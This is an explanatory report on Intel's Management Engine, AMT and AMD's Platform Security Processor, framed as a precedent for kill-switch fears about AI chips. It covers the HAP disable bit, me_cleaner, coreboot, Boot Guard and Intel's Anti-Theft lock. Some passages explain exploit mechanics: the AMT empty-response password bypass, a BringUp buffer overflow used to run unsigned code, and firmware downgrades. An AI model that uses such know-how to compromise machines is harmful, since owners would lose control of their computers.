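# The Intel Management Engine and hidden firmware as a precedent for kill-switch fears about AI chips

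## What the Intel Management Engine and AMD's security processor are

The Intel Management Engine (ME) is a small second computer inside most PCs with Intel processors. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and it works independently of the owner's operating system. Intel has put it in nearly all its chipsets (the chips that connect the main processor to the rest of the machine) since 2008, and now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). AMD, Intel's main competitor, has included a similar component, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), in its processors since 2013 and now sells it as AMD Secure Technology. Both companies write the firmware for these components (software stored in a device's own chips that runs before and beneath the operating system) and keep it closed, so owners cannot inspect the source code or substitute their own. The arrangement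 drew suspicion years before similar fears arose about AI chips.

### Inside the Management Engine

According to Intel's white paper on the engine's security (2022), the Management Engine (ME) has a 32-bit processor derived from the old Intel 486 design and between 512 kilobytes and 1.9 megabytes of private memory that the main processor cannot read. Its operating system is derived from Minix, a compact system that originated in academia. *TPM-FAIL* (2019), a paper on security hardware, reports that Intel adopted Minix for the ME with its Skylake generation of processors. The firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, alongside the BIOS, the software that starts the PC.

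The ME runs whenever the motherboard has power, even if the PC is off. Intel tells customers that this "small, low-power computer subsystem" performs tasks while the system is asleep, starting up or running.

Accounts differ on how much of the machine the ME can access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wrote in May 2017 that the ME has direct access to system memory, the screen, the keyboard and the network. Intel is more guarded in its white paper, which mentions "a limited number of interfaces", including the wired and wireless network. The security company Positive Technologies, whose researchers have spent years studying Intel hardware, agrees with EFF. Its paper *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* says the ME has unrestricted access to memory and to hardware containing user data. The paper also calls the ME's security architecture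 "highly reliable", so the company does not appear biased against Intel. The reference site WikiChip reports that the ME shares the network hardware with the main operating system, which does not detect this, though Intel has said that special monitoring tools can.

The ME runs only firmware that carries Intel's cryptographic signature. Intel makes the signature with a private key that it keeps in a secured facility. A fingerprint of the matching public key is stored in the chipset's read-only memory, which cannot be changed after manufacture. At start-up the ME uses that fingerprint to check the firmware, and code that fails the check does not run. This stops both an attacker who rewrites the flash chip and an owner who wants to install smaller or more open firmware. The signature proves that the code came from Intel and has not been altered since, but it does not show what the code does.

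In their talk *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, Intel engineers Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019) divided the ME's work into starting the machine, providing security services and managing the machine remotely. The security services include a firmware version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores cryptographic keys, such as those for disk encryption. The ME also supports Boot Guard, which checks that the BIOS is authentic, and copy protection for video.

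Owners can't simply remove the ME, because a PC with all of its ME firmware erased would not start. When power arrives, the ME's processor first runs code from its read-only memory, which loads the next stage from flash and verifies its signature. That stage then loads a patch into the power-management controller, a separate block of circuitry, while the main processor is still waiting in reset. According to Intel, a system cannot boot without a proper patch there. The ME also configures the chipset's clocks.

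### AMT, the part that allows remote control

Active Management Technology (AMT) is an Intel feature for business PCs that runs on the ME. It lets a company's IT staff control a computer over the network without relying on its operating system, which is called out-of-band management. An administrator can see the screen, use the keyboard and mouse, turn the power on or off, and start the machine from a disk image stored elsewhere. Much of this works even when the PC is switched off, provided it still has power and a network connection.

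Nearly every Intel PC has an ME, but far fewer have AMT. According to Intel's white paper, consumer models, the low-power Atom line and servers don't include it. Apple's Intel-based Macs had MEs too, but EFF noted that they shipped without AMT. EFF explained that PCs with AMT commonly arrived with it enabled but not "provisioned", meaning that it had no password yet and was not listening for commands. An administrator usually has to provision AMT, although a PC maker can arrange for it to happen by default.

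Controlling AMT also gives an attacker less power than controlling the ME. Someone who gets into AMT can operate the PC as if sitting at it, or start it from another operating system, but can't read its memory directly, which would require running code on the ME itself. The distinction mattered in May 2017, when EFF was responding to a newly announced flaw that let attackers bypass AMT's password.

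Popular accounts often confuse the ME with AMT. Hackaday's *Neutralizing Intel's Management Engine* (2016) says that "the ME can be used remotely even if the PC is powered off". This is true only of PCs that have AMT, and only after someone has set it up. BestVPN's *Intel Management Engine* likewise lists remote power control among the ME's capabilities, just after explaining that all Intel chipsets since early 2008 contain an ME. A reader of either page would conclude that a stranger could switch on almost any Intel PC.

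Critics reply that AMT relies on network access that the ME has anyway. TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor?* pointed out in 2016 that an owner can turn AMT off in the BIOS but cannot know whether the ME can turn it back on, since only Intel knows what the firmware contains. This is a fair objection to treating the AMT setting as a complete answer, but it concerns what owners can verify and is not evidence that the ME has ever turned AMT back on.

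### AMD's counterpart

The PSP is an ARM processor, of the general type found in phones, inside AMD's processor chips. On Ryzen, AMD's line for PCs, it initialises the chip, begins the chain of checks on start-up software, provides a protected environment for sensitive programs, and hosts a firmware TPM (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023, *faulTPM*). It runs before the main processor cores do. Its read-only code verifies AMD's root key, then uses that key to verify the next stage of firmware, which prepares the main memory. The PSP then copies the first start-up code for the main cores into memory and starts them, so an AMD machine depends on its hidden processor at least as directly as an Intel machine does.

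The best argument for denying owners control of firmware comes from an additional job the PSP does on AMD's servers. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, and some customers do not want to trust the company that owns the hardware. AMD therefore encrypts each virtual machine's memory and has the PSP manage the keys. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), a study of that scheme, calls it "paramount" that the machine's owner should not control the PSP's firmware. If the owner could replace the firmware, the customer would have no protection. The customer must instead trust AMD, with little evidence to judge whether that trust is justified. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the PSP and the hardware around it as "completely proprietary black boxes".

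The main difference between the PSP and Intel's Management Engine is remote management. Jacob and colleagues do not list it among the PSP's duties on PCs, nor do Shen and Qin list it for servers. Neither paper tried to cover every function, so their lists are good evidence of what the PSP is mainly for but weaker evidence of what it lacks. Intel's annual platform security report, by contrast, promotes chip-level control of keyboard, screen and mouse as a primary tool for recovering crashed PCs (Intel, 2026).

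### The distrust, and Intel's denial

EFF's post of May 2017 made four demands of Intel:

- document the software modules that come preinstalled on the ME, and the interfaces to them;
- give customers a way to audit the code for vulnerabilities;
- offer a supported way to disable the ME or, failing that, a minimal firmware that outsiders can audit;
- where other security features need the ME, offer firmware that performs those functions and nothing else.

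EFF's post argued that firmware will always contain bugs because people make mistakes, and that bugs are worse in a component this privileged, which the operating system cannot observe and the owner cannot remove. The post does not use the word "backdoor". EFF doubted that Intel's processors would be suitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure until Intel acted. There was no known general way to switch off the ME at the time, but a few months later researchers reported an undocumented setting, the HAP bit, that mostly disabled it. The concern extended beyond campaigners. Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer* reported that Google wanted to remove the ME from all its servers.

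The free-software movement objects on different grounds. It holds that people should be able to study, change and replace all the software on their own computers, so even a flawless ME would be unacceptable to it. The Free Software Foundation's article *The Intel Management Engine* calls the engine an attack on users' freedom, says AMD's PSP has "similar issues", and advises people who want an Intel machine to use an older one with no ME or with the ME disabled. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel's Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* reported that the same community was urging AMD to open the PSP's code.

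Others, including the security specialist Damien Zammit and the developers of Libreboot, a free replacement for the BIOS, went further and accused Intel of building a backdoor. According to TechRepublic's summary of Zammit's case, the ME can read all of memory without the main processor detecting it, can send and receive network traffic past the operating system's firewall, and runs code that nobody outside Intel has seen. These claims describe what the ME could do. Andy Patrizio, a blogger quoted in Slashdot's *Is the 'Secret' Chip In Intel CPUs Really That Dangerous?*, dismissed the whole argument as "a giant what-if scenario".

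Steve Grobman, a chief technology officer, wrote on the Intel Security blog that "Intel does not put back doors in its products" and that its products do not give Intel access to or control of a computer without the user's explicit permission. On an undated policy page, Intel prohibited any intentional step to allow "undocumented device access" and promised that, while complying with the law wherever it does business, it would "vigorously oppose" any law compelling it to build in such access. AMD spokesman Michael Silverman also called allegations of hardware back doors "unfounded", according to TweakTown's *AMD responds to hardware backdoor allegations*.

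Grobman's statement, even if true, addresses only the allegation of a backdoor. EFF would still want an off switch for firmware with accidental bugs, and the Free Software Foundation would still want the source code. An Intel spokesperson said in 2016 that the ME is proprietary and "very secure", and that Intel does not share its source code.

### Vulnerability, backdoor and kill switch

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word for several things.

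A **vulnerability** is an unintended flaw that lets someone do what the design forbids. An example is a hotel-room lock that a stiff plastic card can open because the maker left too wide a gap.

A **backdoor** is a means of access that somebody deliberately built in and hid from the owner, like a spare key a builder keeps without telling the homebuyer.

A **kill switch** is a function that lets someone other than the owner stop a device from working. Some car lenders install one that blocks the starter when the borrower misses payments. A kill switch need not be secret, since the loan contract may describe it in full.

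AMT, as Intel documents it, is none of these. A company that uses AMT to turn off its own PCs at night is controlling machines it owns. But if an intruder found a flaw in AMT's password check, they could use the same power command as a kill switch against the company, without Intel having intended it.

The sources use "backdoor" and "kill switch" more loosely. TechRepublic defined a backdoor broadly, as any method of bypassing normal authentication, and concluded that the ME "of course" is one, but doubted that Intel meant any harm. On the mailing list of coreboot, another project for open start-up firmware, a contributor signing as Mike (2018) argued that there is no technical difference between a backdoor and a "frontdoor", which he described as the US intelligence agencies' term for a backdoor that only they can currently use. Nico Huber objected to his claim that the ME was "undoubtedly"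 a backdoor. The headline of The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* referred to the HAP bit, which is nearly the opposite of the kill switch people fear, because it disables the ME and leaves the owner's computer working.

Four kinds of evidence can help tell a kill switch, a backdoor and a vulnerability apart. The first comes from taking the firmware apart, which is the most direct way to find out what functions it has. Researchers can find a kill switch well this way, because code that halts a machine on a remote command is recognisable. It is harder to separate a backdoor from a vulnerability, because a programmer could disguise a deliberate way in as a mistake. The findings also hold only for the version examined, and manufacturers issue new ones.

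The record of machines in use shows what attackers have done and whether anyone has caught the hidden processor doing something unexplained. An operating system may not detect the ME's network traffic, but other equipment on the network can record it. Years without suspicious traffic would be strong evidence against routine spying, but much weaker evidence against a function held in reserve for a crisis.

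The credibility of an accusation or denial depends on the speaker's knowledge and motives. Zammit had no access to the source code. Intel does, but it also has a commercial interest in defending its processors. Published designs show which capabilities a manufacturer acknowledges, as Intel does with AMT, and give researchers something to compare with the firmware they take apart. A function that appears in the firmware but in no published document deserves suspicion, though it may prove harmless.

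## What taking the firmware apart showed: the HAP bit, me_cleaner and coreboot

The HAP bit is the best-known function researchers found in the ME's firmware that Intel had not publicly documented. Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies announced the discovery in August 2017 after studying ME 11, the version Intel introduced in 2015.

### How the researchers found it

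Intel compresses ME 11's modules with Huffman coding, which gives common patterns short codes and rare patterns long ones. Outsiders could not previously read the modules because Intel had not published the tables that match codes to patterns. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* explains that researchers at Positive Technologies reconstructed the tables and released a program that unpacks the firmware. Their work was easier because Intel had just moved the ME to the same processor family as the PC itself, for which good analysis tools already existed.

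The researchers found the clue in utilities that Intel gives motherboard makers for setting a few ME options. Intel does not offer these to the public, but copies are easy to find online. They extracted configuration files from the utilities and noticed a field called "reserve_hap", with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". They searched the web for the name and connected it to a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

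They set the bit to see what would happen. A status utility reported "Alt Disable Mode", and the ME stopped responding to the operating system. To find out why, they turned to the code of BringUp, the module that starts the hardware, which works through five main stages:

1. BringUp finds out why the machine is starting and which mode applies. HAP is one of several modes that switch off the main ME functions.
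2. It sets the clocks and initialises Boot Guard, the feature that checks the BIOS.
3. It waits for confirmation that the main processor has started.
4. It sets up the ME's internal hardware and waits for the BIOS to report that the PC's memory is ready.
5. It normally launches the rest of the ME's processes. In HAP mode it enters a loop instead, and leaves it only for a power event such as a restart or shutdown.

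### What the bit stops and what keeps running

By the fifth stage, the main processor is running and the memory is ready, so the PC works normally, despite headlines about a "secret kill switch". AMT and the other applications never start.

By then, the ME has already run its read-only code, its first loader, its kernel, a system library and BringUp. Positive Technologies warned that the HAP bit does not protect against flaws in any of these. In a coreboot mailing list thread named after the article, Timothy Pearson (2017) of Raptor Engineering called the ME "limited but NOT disabled" and said that attackers could still exploit what remained.

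Intel has since changed BringUp, the part that Pearson worried about. According to Intel, BringUp has run with reduced privileges since version 12, and by design it can no longer create ME processes or reach the firmware's root keys. An attacker who took over BringUp on a newer machine should therefore gain less. Later machines still have a HAP bit, but their start-up code differs somewhat from the code Positive Technologies described.

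The researchers had two reasons to think the ME stays stopped. When they deleted modules that the ME normally needs and set the HAP bit, the ME did not crash, which suggests it never tried to load them. They also searched the kernel, loader and library for code that could exit HAP mode and found none. The deletion test is the better evidence because it does not depend on the researchers understanding every line of code.

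In HAP mode, BringUp sets an extra bit in Boot Guard's policy. When the researchers published, they did not yet know what that bit controls, but they hoped to find out soon. If it loosened the check on start-up firmware, an owner who used HAP would be giving up one protection to gain another.

### Why Intel added it

Intel confirmed the connection to the government programme. It told the researchers that it had made the change "at the request of equipment manufacturers", whose customer was evaluating High Assurance Platform. It said the change had received only limited testing and was not an officially supported configuration. The Register asked separately and received the same statement, in which Intel did not name the NSA.

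Positive Technologies accepted the explanation. Its researchers thought that government agencies typically want to reduce the chance of information leaking through side channels, and that a mostly inactive ME offers fewer of them.

Others have used the bit as evidence against a backdoor. In their December 2017 talk *Intel ME*, Skochinsky and Corna asked why the US government would request such a switch if it already controlled Intel. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an agency with a secret way into other people's MEs would still want its own machines closed in case a rival found the same way in. Chinese accusers later gave the bit a much more sinister interpretation. The bit does show that at least one government customer was interested in running PCs without most of the ME, and that Intel would build an undocumented function to meet such a request.

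### me_cleaner

Nicola Corna, an electronics student in Milan, had been taking a different approach, deleting firmware until something broke. He had read that a PC without valid ME firmware shuts down after 30 minutes, and reasoned that if it could run that long, it didn't strictly need the firmware. In September 2016 another hobbyist, Trammell Hudson, reported on coreboot's mailing list that he had erased the first 4 kilobytes of the ME's firmware on his laptop and that it had been working for hours. Corna turned the approach into a tool, me_cleaner.

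me_cleaner can remove code from the ME firmware even though the ME runs only code signed by Intel. Intel signs the firmware's sections separately, and the table that lists them has only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate. The signed part of each section includes a hash of each module, but a missing module causes a problem only if the ME needs to load it. me_cleaner can't add or change code, so all the code that remains is Intel's.

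The tool also has to avoid the 30-minute shutdown. Positive Technologies explained that after certain failures the ME enters a recovery mode in which it can run only for a limited time. On older versions, the BringUp module turns off the countdown, so me_cleaner keeps that module. In the *me_cleaner* documentation, Corna guesses that Intel added the shutdown to enforce its Anti-Theft service, which could lock stolen laptops.

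me_cleaner reduces ME versions 6 to 10, which Intel shipped from about 2008 to 2015, from 1.5 or 5 MB to about 90 KB. It removes even the kernel from those versions, but the kernel has to stay in ME 11, which proved harder to shrink. Positive Technologies put the minimum size for ME 11 at 650 KB in August 2017. Corna later gave a figure of about 300 KB, after the tool was updated to remove all but four modules.

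At first me_cleaner did not set the HAP bit, yet the shrunken ME 11 still disabled itself. Positive Technologies found that this was an accident. Deleting the ME's file system made a settings file unreadable, and the ME disabled itself when the setting was missing. This would not have worked on server or low-power mobile versions. Corna later updated the tool to set the HAP bit, along with a similar bit that Igor Skochinsky had found on older versions.

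Deleting firmware disables AMT, the firmware TPM, overclocking and some copy protection for video. coreboot's *ME Cleaner* lists other problems seen on cleaned machines, including random shutdowns. The developers of Dasharo, a version of coreboot maintained by the Polish firmware company 3mdeb, advise against deleting firmware in production without extensive testing. They report that the HAP bit stops the ME more gracefully, without the errors that missing code can cause.

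### coreboot, Libreboot and the Boot Guard lock

coreboot replaces the BIOS but not the ME's firmware, which only Intel can sign. Libreboot is a distribution of coreboot that tries to keep closed code to a minimum, and on laptops from around 2008, such as the ThinkPad X200, it removes the ME's firmware entirely. This works because those machines can start without it.

On recent Intel machines, coreboot depends on closed code. Intel supplies a Firmware Support Package that sets up the memory and processor, and Libreboot estimates that even a very skilled developer would need years to replace it. The processor also has microcode, low-level instructions that only Intel can rewrite. Coreboot's documentation for the Purism Librem 14, one of the best-known privacy laptops, lists both as required. An owner who installs coreboot can therefore read much more of the start-up code than before, but not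 all of it.

Boot Guard is a bigger obstacle, because it can prevent coreboot from running. Intel introduced it in 2013 and lets PC makers decide whether to turn it on. 3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) describes how it works. The PC maker permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the chipset. At start-up, a module signed by Intel compares the key in the firmware with that fingerprint. If they match, it uses the key to check a policy file, which contains fingerprints of the first block of BIOS code. Firmware from anyone else fails the check, which can stop the machine from starting.

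This protects owners from attackers who rewrite the flash chip, but it also blocks coreboot, because installing coreboot means rewriting the same chip. According to 3mdeb's *Introduction to deguard* (2025), NovaCustom and Protectli get around this by buying boards in bulk with unburned fuses, and some large manufacturers never burn them.

An accident in 2025 showed that burning the fuses can't be undone. 3mdeb let owners of two NovaCustom laptop models burn the fuses themselves, but an engineer uploaded a file signed with a temporary test key instead of the real one. The file was available from 24 October to 5 December, and by the time 3mdeb noticed, it had deleted the private half of the test key. Nobody could sign new firmware for the affected laptops, so the only remedy was a new motherboard.

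### Machines sold with the ME disabled

Purism, a US company that sells privacy-focused laptops, announced in October 2017 that its Librem models were available with the ME "completely and verifiably disabled" (Purism, 2017). "Completely" was an overstatement. According to coreboot's documentation, the ME on the later Librem 14 enters a disabled state only after it has started the platform. Verification is also limited, because buyers can inspect Purism's coreboot code and look for messages reporting that the ME has stopped, but they can't inspect the ME code that runs before it stops.

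In 2017 System76, which sells Linux PCs, planned an automatic update to disable the ME on machines with sixth-generation Intel processors or newer, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Computer Vendor System76 To Disable Intel ME Firmware* reported. It later had to turn the ME back on in some laptops because a bug in coreboot had broken the usual sleep mode and the replacement needed the ME. It then fixed the bug and disabled the ME again on most platforms, except for some eleventh-generation chips (System76, 2023). Its current policy is to disable the ME by default on machines with its open firmware unless that would break something such as sleep, according to System76's *What is the Intel Management Engine?*

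In December 2017, buyers noticed that Dell's website offered a PC with the ME disabled. According to PC Perspective (2017), Dell replied that it had offered this option to commercial customers "for a number of years" and had listed it publicly by mistake. Dell disabled the ME at the factory and warned that this could also turn off other functions. So some large customers could buy a PC with the ME disabled before Positive Technologies published anything, while the public was still asking Intel for a way to disable it.

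Dell did not explain its method in that statement. Dasharo's developers list Dell's option under "soft-disabling", in which the BIOS sends the ME a message telling it to stop. The ME firmware must be working to act on that message, and another message can turn the ME back on. None of these sellers offered a PC that Intel had built without the ME. A contributor to the coreboot thread *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled* wrote that Intel doesn't offer such hardware to anyone, and that the HAP bit is the closest it has come to doing so.

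### Processors sold in 2025 and 2026

me_cleaner has not kept up with newer chips. Daniel Maslowski (2025), in *A simple question about the me_cleaner*, pointed out that its last official update was seven years old and that it supports only some older chipsets. Participants in the Purism forum thread *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs* knew of no way to strip the firmware above version 11, and they noted that the HAP bit's position varies between chip models. The margin for error has shrunk too. Dasharo's developers report that newer PCs do not start at all without ME firmware, so the old half-hour of grace has gone.

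The HAP bit still works on some recent machines. Nitrokey's *Disabling Intel Management Engine* describes a menu in its Dasharo firmware that offers both the soft method and HAP. But 3mdeb's *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025), which concerns NovaCustom laptops with Intel's Core Ultra processors, concludes that HAP is unavailable once the Boot Guard fuses are burned, because burning them also permanently locks the part of the flash chip that holds the HAP bit against changes from within the system. Owners of these laptops therefore have to choose between hardware checks on the BIOS and the option of using HAP before they burn the fuses.

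AMD owners have fewer options. Libreboot's developers know of no equivalent of me_cleaner for the PSP, and the main processor cores won't start without PSP firmware signed by AMD. AMD has become more open about other start-up code. It publishes openSIL, source code that projects such as coreboot can use to set up AMD processors. In March 2026, 3mdeb described adding openSIL to a coreboot port for an MSI consumer motherboard as a proof of concept. This work makes more of the BIOS readable but doesn't remove the PSP.

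### How far this evidence goes

Taking firmware apart is a very good way to prove that a function exists. Anyone with the unpacking program can look for the HAP code, and Intel confirmed what the researchers had found. Corna's work provides a further check, because he had identified the four modules that ME 11 needs by deleting the others, and some weeks later Positive Technologies identified the same four by reading the code.

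The lack of source code matters less than critics of the ME often suppose. Skochinsky and Corna argue that compiled code is in one respect better to audit, because it is what the hardware executes, while source code shows only what the programmers meant. They add that researchers had found all the publicly known ME flaws up to then without source code. Their objection to working from compiled code is the time it takes. They also warn that their own conclusions may be wrong.

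Proving that a function does not exist is much harder. The HAP bit had been in ME 11 for about two years before anyone outside Intel announced it, and the researchers noticed it because an Intel employee had labelled it in plain English. A programmer who wanted to hide a remote shutdown command would be unlikely to leave such a label. The team also found the code that sets the extra Boot Guard bit but could not say what the bit did, so reading an instruction does not always show its effect.

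Positive Technologies knew of no public way to read the ME's permanent boot code, so its researchers relied on early firmware found online that seemed to contain a copy. They were confident that the two were practically the same, but could not compare them. Unpacking the firmware also doesn't show what the circuits do, so a shutdown function built into the silicon could be absent from every file on the flash chip.

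## What flaws, attacks and a remote-lock product showed in machines in use

In 2017 researchers twice showed that flaws could give outsiders powers over Intel's hidden processor that only Intel or a company's IT staff should have had. Attackers have used at least one of those flaws, and a spying group used AMT, Intel's remote-management feature, without exploiting a flaw. Intel had also spent several years promoting a technology that could lock a laptop remotely, the closest real case of remote disabling in PC chips.

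### The AMT password flaw of May 2017

On 1 May 2017 Intel announced that attackers could take over AMT without knowing its password. Maksim Malyutin of the security company Embedi had reported the flaw, CVE-2017-5689. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2017-5689 Detail*, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

Administrators log in to AMT through a web page. AMT sends the browser a random value, and the browser combines it with the password to compute a 32-character response, which it sends instead of the password. AMT does the same calculation and compares the results.

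*Intel AMT. Stealth Breakthrough*, by Evdokimov, Ermolov and Malyutin, traces the error to how the firmware compared the response it received with the correct one. The firmware used a standard function that compares two pieces of text up to a given number of characters, but it took that number from the length of the received response instead of the correct one. If an attacker sent an empty response, the function compared zero characters and found no difference, so AMT let the attacker in as "admin". The researchers demonstrated this by typing a wrong password and using a script of about ten lines to blank the response on its way to AMT.

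The attack worked over a network only if someone had provisioned AMT and the attacker could reach its network ports. It worked whatever operating system the PC ran, even if the PC was switched off. Attackers could reach some vulnerable machines from the internet, but others only from inside the company's network. According to Intel (2017), the flaw did not affect consumer PCs with consumer firmware, or servers running Intel's separate server firmware. It did affect some machines outside offices, including more than a dozen models of Siemens industrial PC listed by NVD.

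A PC could still be attacked if AMT had not been provisioned. Intel also described a local attack, with a severity score of 8.4, in which someone with an ordinary account on the PC could provision the management features and then take control of them.

Evdokimov and colleagues also turned on AMT in some desktop PCs that Intel had not sold as supporting it. Their program sent messages from Windows to the ME to start its network access, set an administrator password and assign an address. It worked on some older boards with the larger version of the ME firmware, but remote control of the screen and keyboard was unavailable if the processor was not a business model. The owners of such PCs had no menu for turning AMT off again. An attacker would first need enough control of Windows to install a driver, so this was a way to stay hidden in a PC rather than break into one. But it showed that the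 AMT code was present on some machines whose owners had no reason to expect it.

The flaw had existed for about seven years. It affected firmware versions 6.0 to 11.6, and Evdokimov and colleagues date the first chipsets with version 6 to 2010. Intel produced corrected firmware for every affected generation, but owners had to get it from their PC's manufacturer. Owners whose manufacturer offered no update could only follow Intel's guide to reducing the risk.

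### Running unsigned code on the ME

The AMT flaw gave an attacker administrator powers, but not control of the ME itself. At the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2017, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, two of the Positive Technologies researchers who had found the HAP bit, showed how to run their own code on ME 11.

Ermolov and Goryachy attacked BringUp, the module that starts the hardware. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* explains that BringUp reads a settings file for a debugging component into 808 bytes of memory without checking that the file fits. A larger file overwrites the neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow. Intel's signature does not cover this file, so an attacker can change it without the ME detecting the change.

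To guard against this kind of attack, Intel had the ME place a random value after the buffer and stop the process if the value had changed when the function finished. The researchers took control before this check ran. The ME kept some of the process's records further along in the same block of memory, including a pointer that determined where it would write the file. Because the ME read the file in pieces, one piece could replace the pointer, and the next would go wherever the attacker chose. The researchers then combined fragments of Intel's own code to load a new module and run it with the highest privileges.

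To plant the oversized file, an attacker had to write to the ME's part of the flash chip. They could do this with a hardware programmer attached to the chip, or from within the system if the PC's manufacturer had left the flash settings too open. Ermolov and Goryachy thought a remote attack was possible only if the attacker could log in to AMT, the BIOS had an option to allow rewriting of the flash, and the BIOS password was blank or known. The May flaw could let an attacker log in to AMT on a PC that nobody had updated.

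Intel published its advisory on 20 November 2017, nearly five months after the researchers reported the problem. After its own review of the firmware, the company listed eight flaws in the ME and its equivalents for servers and low-power chips (Intel, 2017). The flaws affected first- to eighth-generation Core processors, though in the older generations only business PCs had them. Only one flaw could be exploited over a network, and only by an attacker with administrator access. Intel warned that an attacker could run code "outside the visibility of the user and operating system", which is what critics of the ME had long feared. It planned no update for ME versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported, although it had issued corrected firmware for both after the May flaw.

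Updating the firmware did not fully solve the problem. Positive Technologies (2017) pointed out that an attacker who could write to the ME's part of the flash chip could put back an older, vulnerable version. The ME would accept it because Intel's signature on the old firmware was still valid. Setting the HAP bit did not solve the problem either, because BringUp still runs.

The flaw also helped researchers study the ME. Ermolov and Goryachy used it to turn on the chip's debugging port and copy the permanent boot code, which they had previously known only from a copy in early firmware. Outsiders could inspect this code only because Intel had made a mistake.

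### Known attacks

In June 2017 Microsoft described how a spying group it calls PLATINUM used AMT to move files secretly. The group's tool communicated through Serial-over-LAN, an AMT function that gives an administrator a text connection to a PC. The ME handles this traffic with its own network software, so a firewall running on the PC can't detect or block it. The connection works even if the owner has turned off networking in the operating system.

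PLATINUM did not exploit a flaw in AMT. Serial-over-LAN is off by default and requires a username and password. Microsoft did not know whether the group had stolen the credentials or set up AMT itself. Either way, the group must already have had administrator privileges on the PCs. Microsoft found the tool on only a handful of computers, all at organisations in Southeast Asia, and knew of no earlier malware that had misused the chipset in this way.

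The case supports one of the critics' main technical claims, that traffic through the ME can bypass the PC's defences. It also shows that such traffic can be detected, because part of PLATINUM's tool ran in Windows, where Microsoft could adapt its security software to recognise the tool's behaviour. An attacker whose code ran entirely on the ME would leave fewer traces in Windows.

Less is publicly known about attacks using the May 2017 password flaw. On 28 January 2022, almost five years after Intel announced the flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. NVD's entry does not identify the attackers or their victims. CIRCL's copy of the flaw's record, *CVE-2017-5689 (GCVE-0-2017-5689)* (2017), includes a CISA assessment from February 2025 that lists exploitation as "active". That label may only reflect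 the earlier catalogue entry, so it is weak evidence of new attacks in 2025.

### AMD's record, and the state of both in 2026

AMD's PSP has had serious flaws too. In March 2018 CTS Labs, an Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and chipsets, several of them in the PSP. It had given AMD less than a day's notice, although researchers commonly allow about 90 days for a fix, and it disclosed on its website that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. Many security specialists condemned how CTS Labs handled the announcement, but AMD confirmed the flaws about a week later and promised firmware updates. AMD stressed that an attacker would need administrator access to use any of them. Such an attacker already controls the operating system, but could use the PSP to hide beneath it.

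A few months earlier, owners of some Ryzen motherboards had noticed a new BIOS option that appeared to disable the PSP. The PSP has to start the main processor cores, so the option could at most have turned off some of the PSP's later functions.

Intel and AMD were still dealing with flaws of this kind in the years up to 2026. In its 2026 security report, Intel calculated that between 2023 and 2025 AMD had reported seven times as many flaws as Intel in "hardware Root-of-Trust firmware", the code on which a machine's other security checks depend. Intel used both companies' public data, but it was comparing itself with its main competitor in a document partly intended to help sell its processors. The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people look and how much each company discloses, so it is a poor measure of which processor is safer.

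The same report describes EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers disclosed in March 2025. It affected how AMD's main processors check microcode signatures. AMD had used an unsuitable cryptographic function and a key shared across processors, so an attacker could potentially forge an update that the chip would accept as AMD's own. EntrySign shows that a signature requirement can fail to keep out other people's code, although the flaw was not in the PSP.

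### Intel Anti-Theft Technology

Intel once advertised the ability to disable a PC remotely. In December 2010, Siles reported in *Intel's new processors have a remote kill switch (Anti-Theft 3.0)* that forthcoming processors would let users shut down a lost or stolen computer over a mobile-phone connection. Siles described the function as part of the processor itself, but Skochinsky found it in the ME's firmware, as a module called Theft Deterrence Technology (*Intel ME Secrets*, 2014).

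Skochinsky listed three events that could lock the laptop:

- it failed to check in with a server within a set period;
- it checked in and the server reported that it was stolen;
- it received a command known as a "poison pill", which could arrive as a text message if the laptop had a mobile connection.

A locked laptop would not start its operating system, even with a new hard drive. It could display the owner's contact details, and the owner could unlock it with a password or code. According to a 2011 Intel brief, the lock could also hide data needed to open the laptop's encrypted drive, so even someone with the right passphrase could not read the files.

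Principled Technologies' *Advantages of Intel® vPro™ Technologies for Healthcare Providers in Notebook Theft Scenarios* (2011) describes a test of the system that Intel paid for. The testers used three laptops and a tablet with tracking software from Absolute Software. They left the machines switched off until the check-in period had passed, and each one locked as soon as it was turned on. In another test, they drew a boundary around their office on a map and took the machines home. The software located each machine by GPS or Wi-Fi and alerted the customer if it had left the area. The customer could then decide whether to lock it.

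Laptops were locked mainly on the authority of their owners, or of the IT department in a company. Consumers could lock theirs from a website and, according to McAfee's *Intel® Anti-Theft Service Help*, turn off the automatic timer while on holiday. But owners did not have sole control. To freeze a machine remotely through Absolute's service, the testers needed both the customer's password and an authorisation code from Absolute. The lock also depended on the service company's servers.

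Intel's anti-theft technology did nothing until the owner activated it through a paid or trial subscription. Tom's Hardware's *Intel vPro In 2012, Small Business Advantage, And Anti-Theft Tech* named four companies offering the service, including Intel, and found the feature "available, but not active" on its test machine. So a laptop could contain a working lock its owner had never asked for. Nothing in Intel's brief suggests that Intel could activate it without the owner, but most owners had no way to check.

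The lock, like AMT's power command, would have become a kill switch only if an intruder or a service company had used it against the owner. Skochinsky thought the feature was "probably a good target" for further security research. Nvidia later made a similar point when it argued that kill switches in AI chips would invite attackers.

Intel discontinued its Anti-Theft Service on 31 March 2015 and ended support on 31 December, according to its page *Error Message*. Intel does not explain why on that page, which it was still maintaining in 2023, but advises people whose computers still display the lock message to contact McAfee or the PC's manufacturer.

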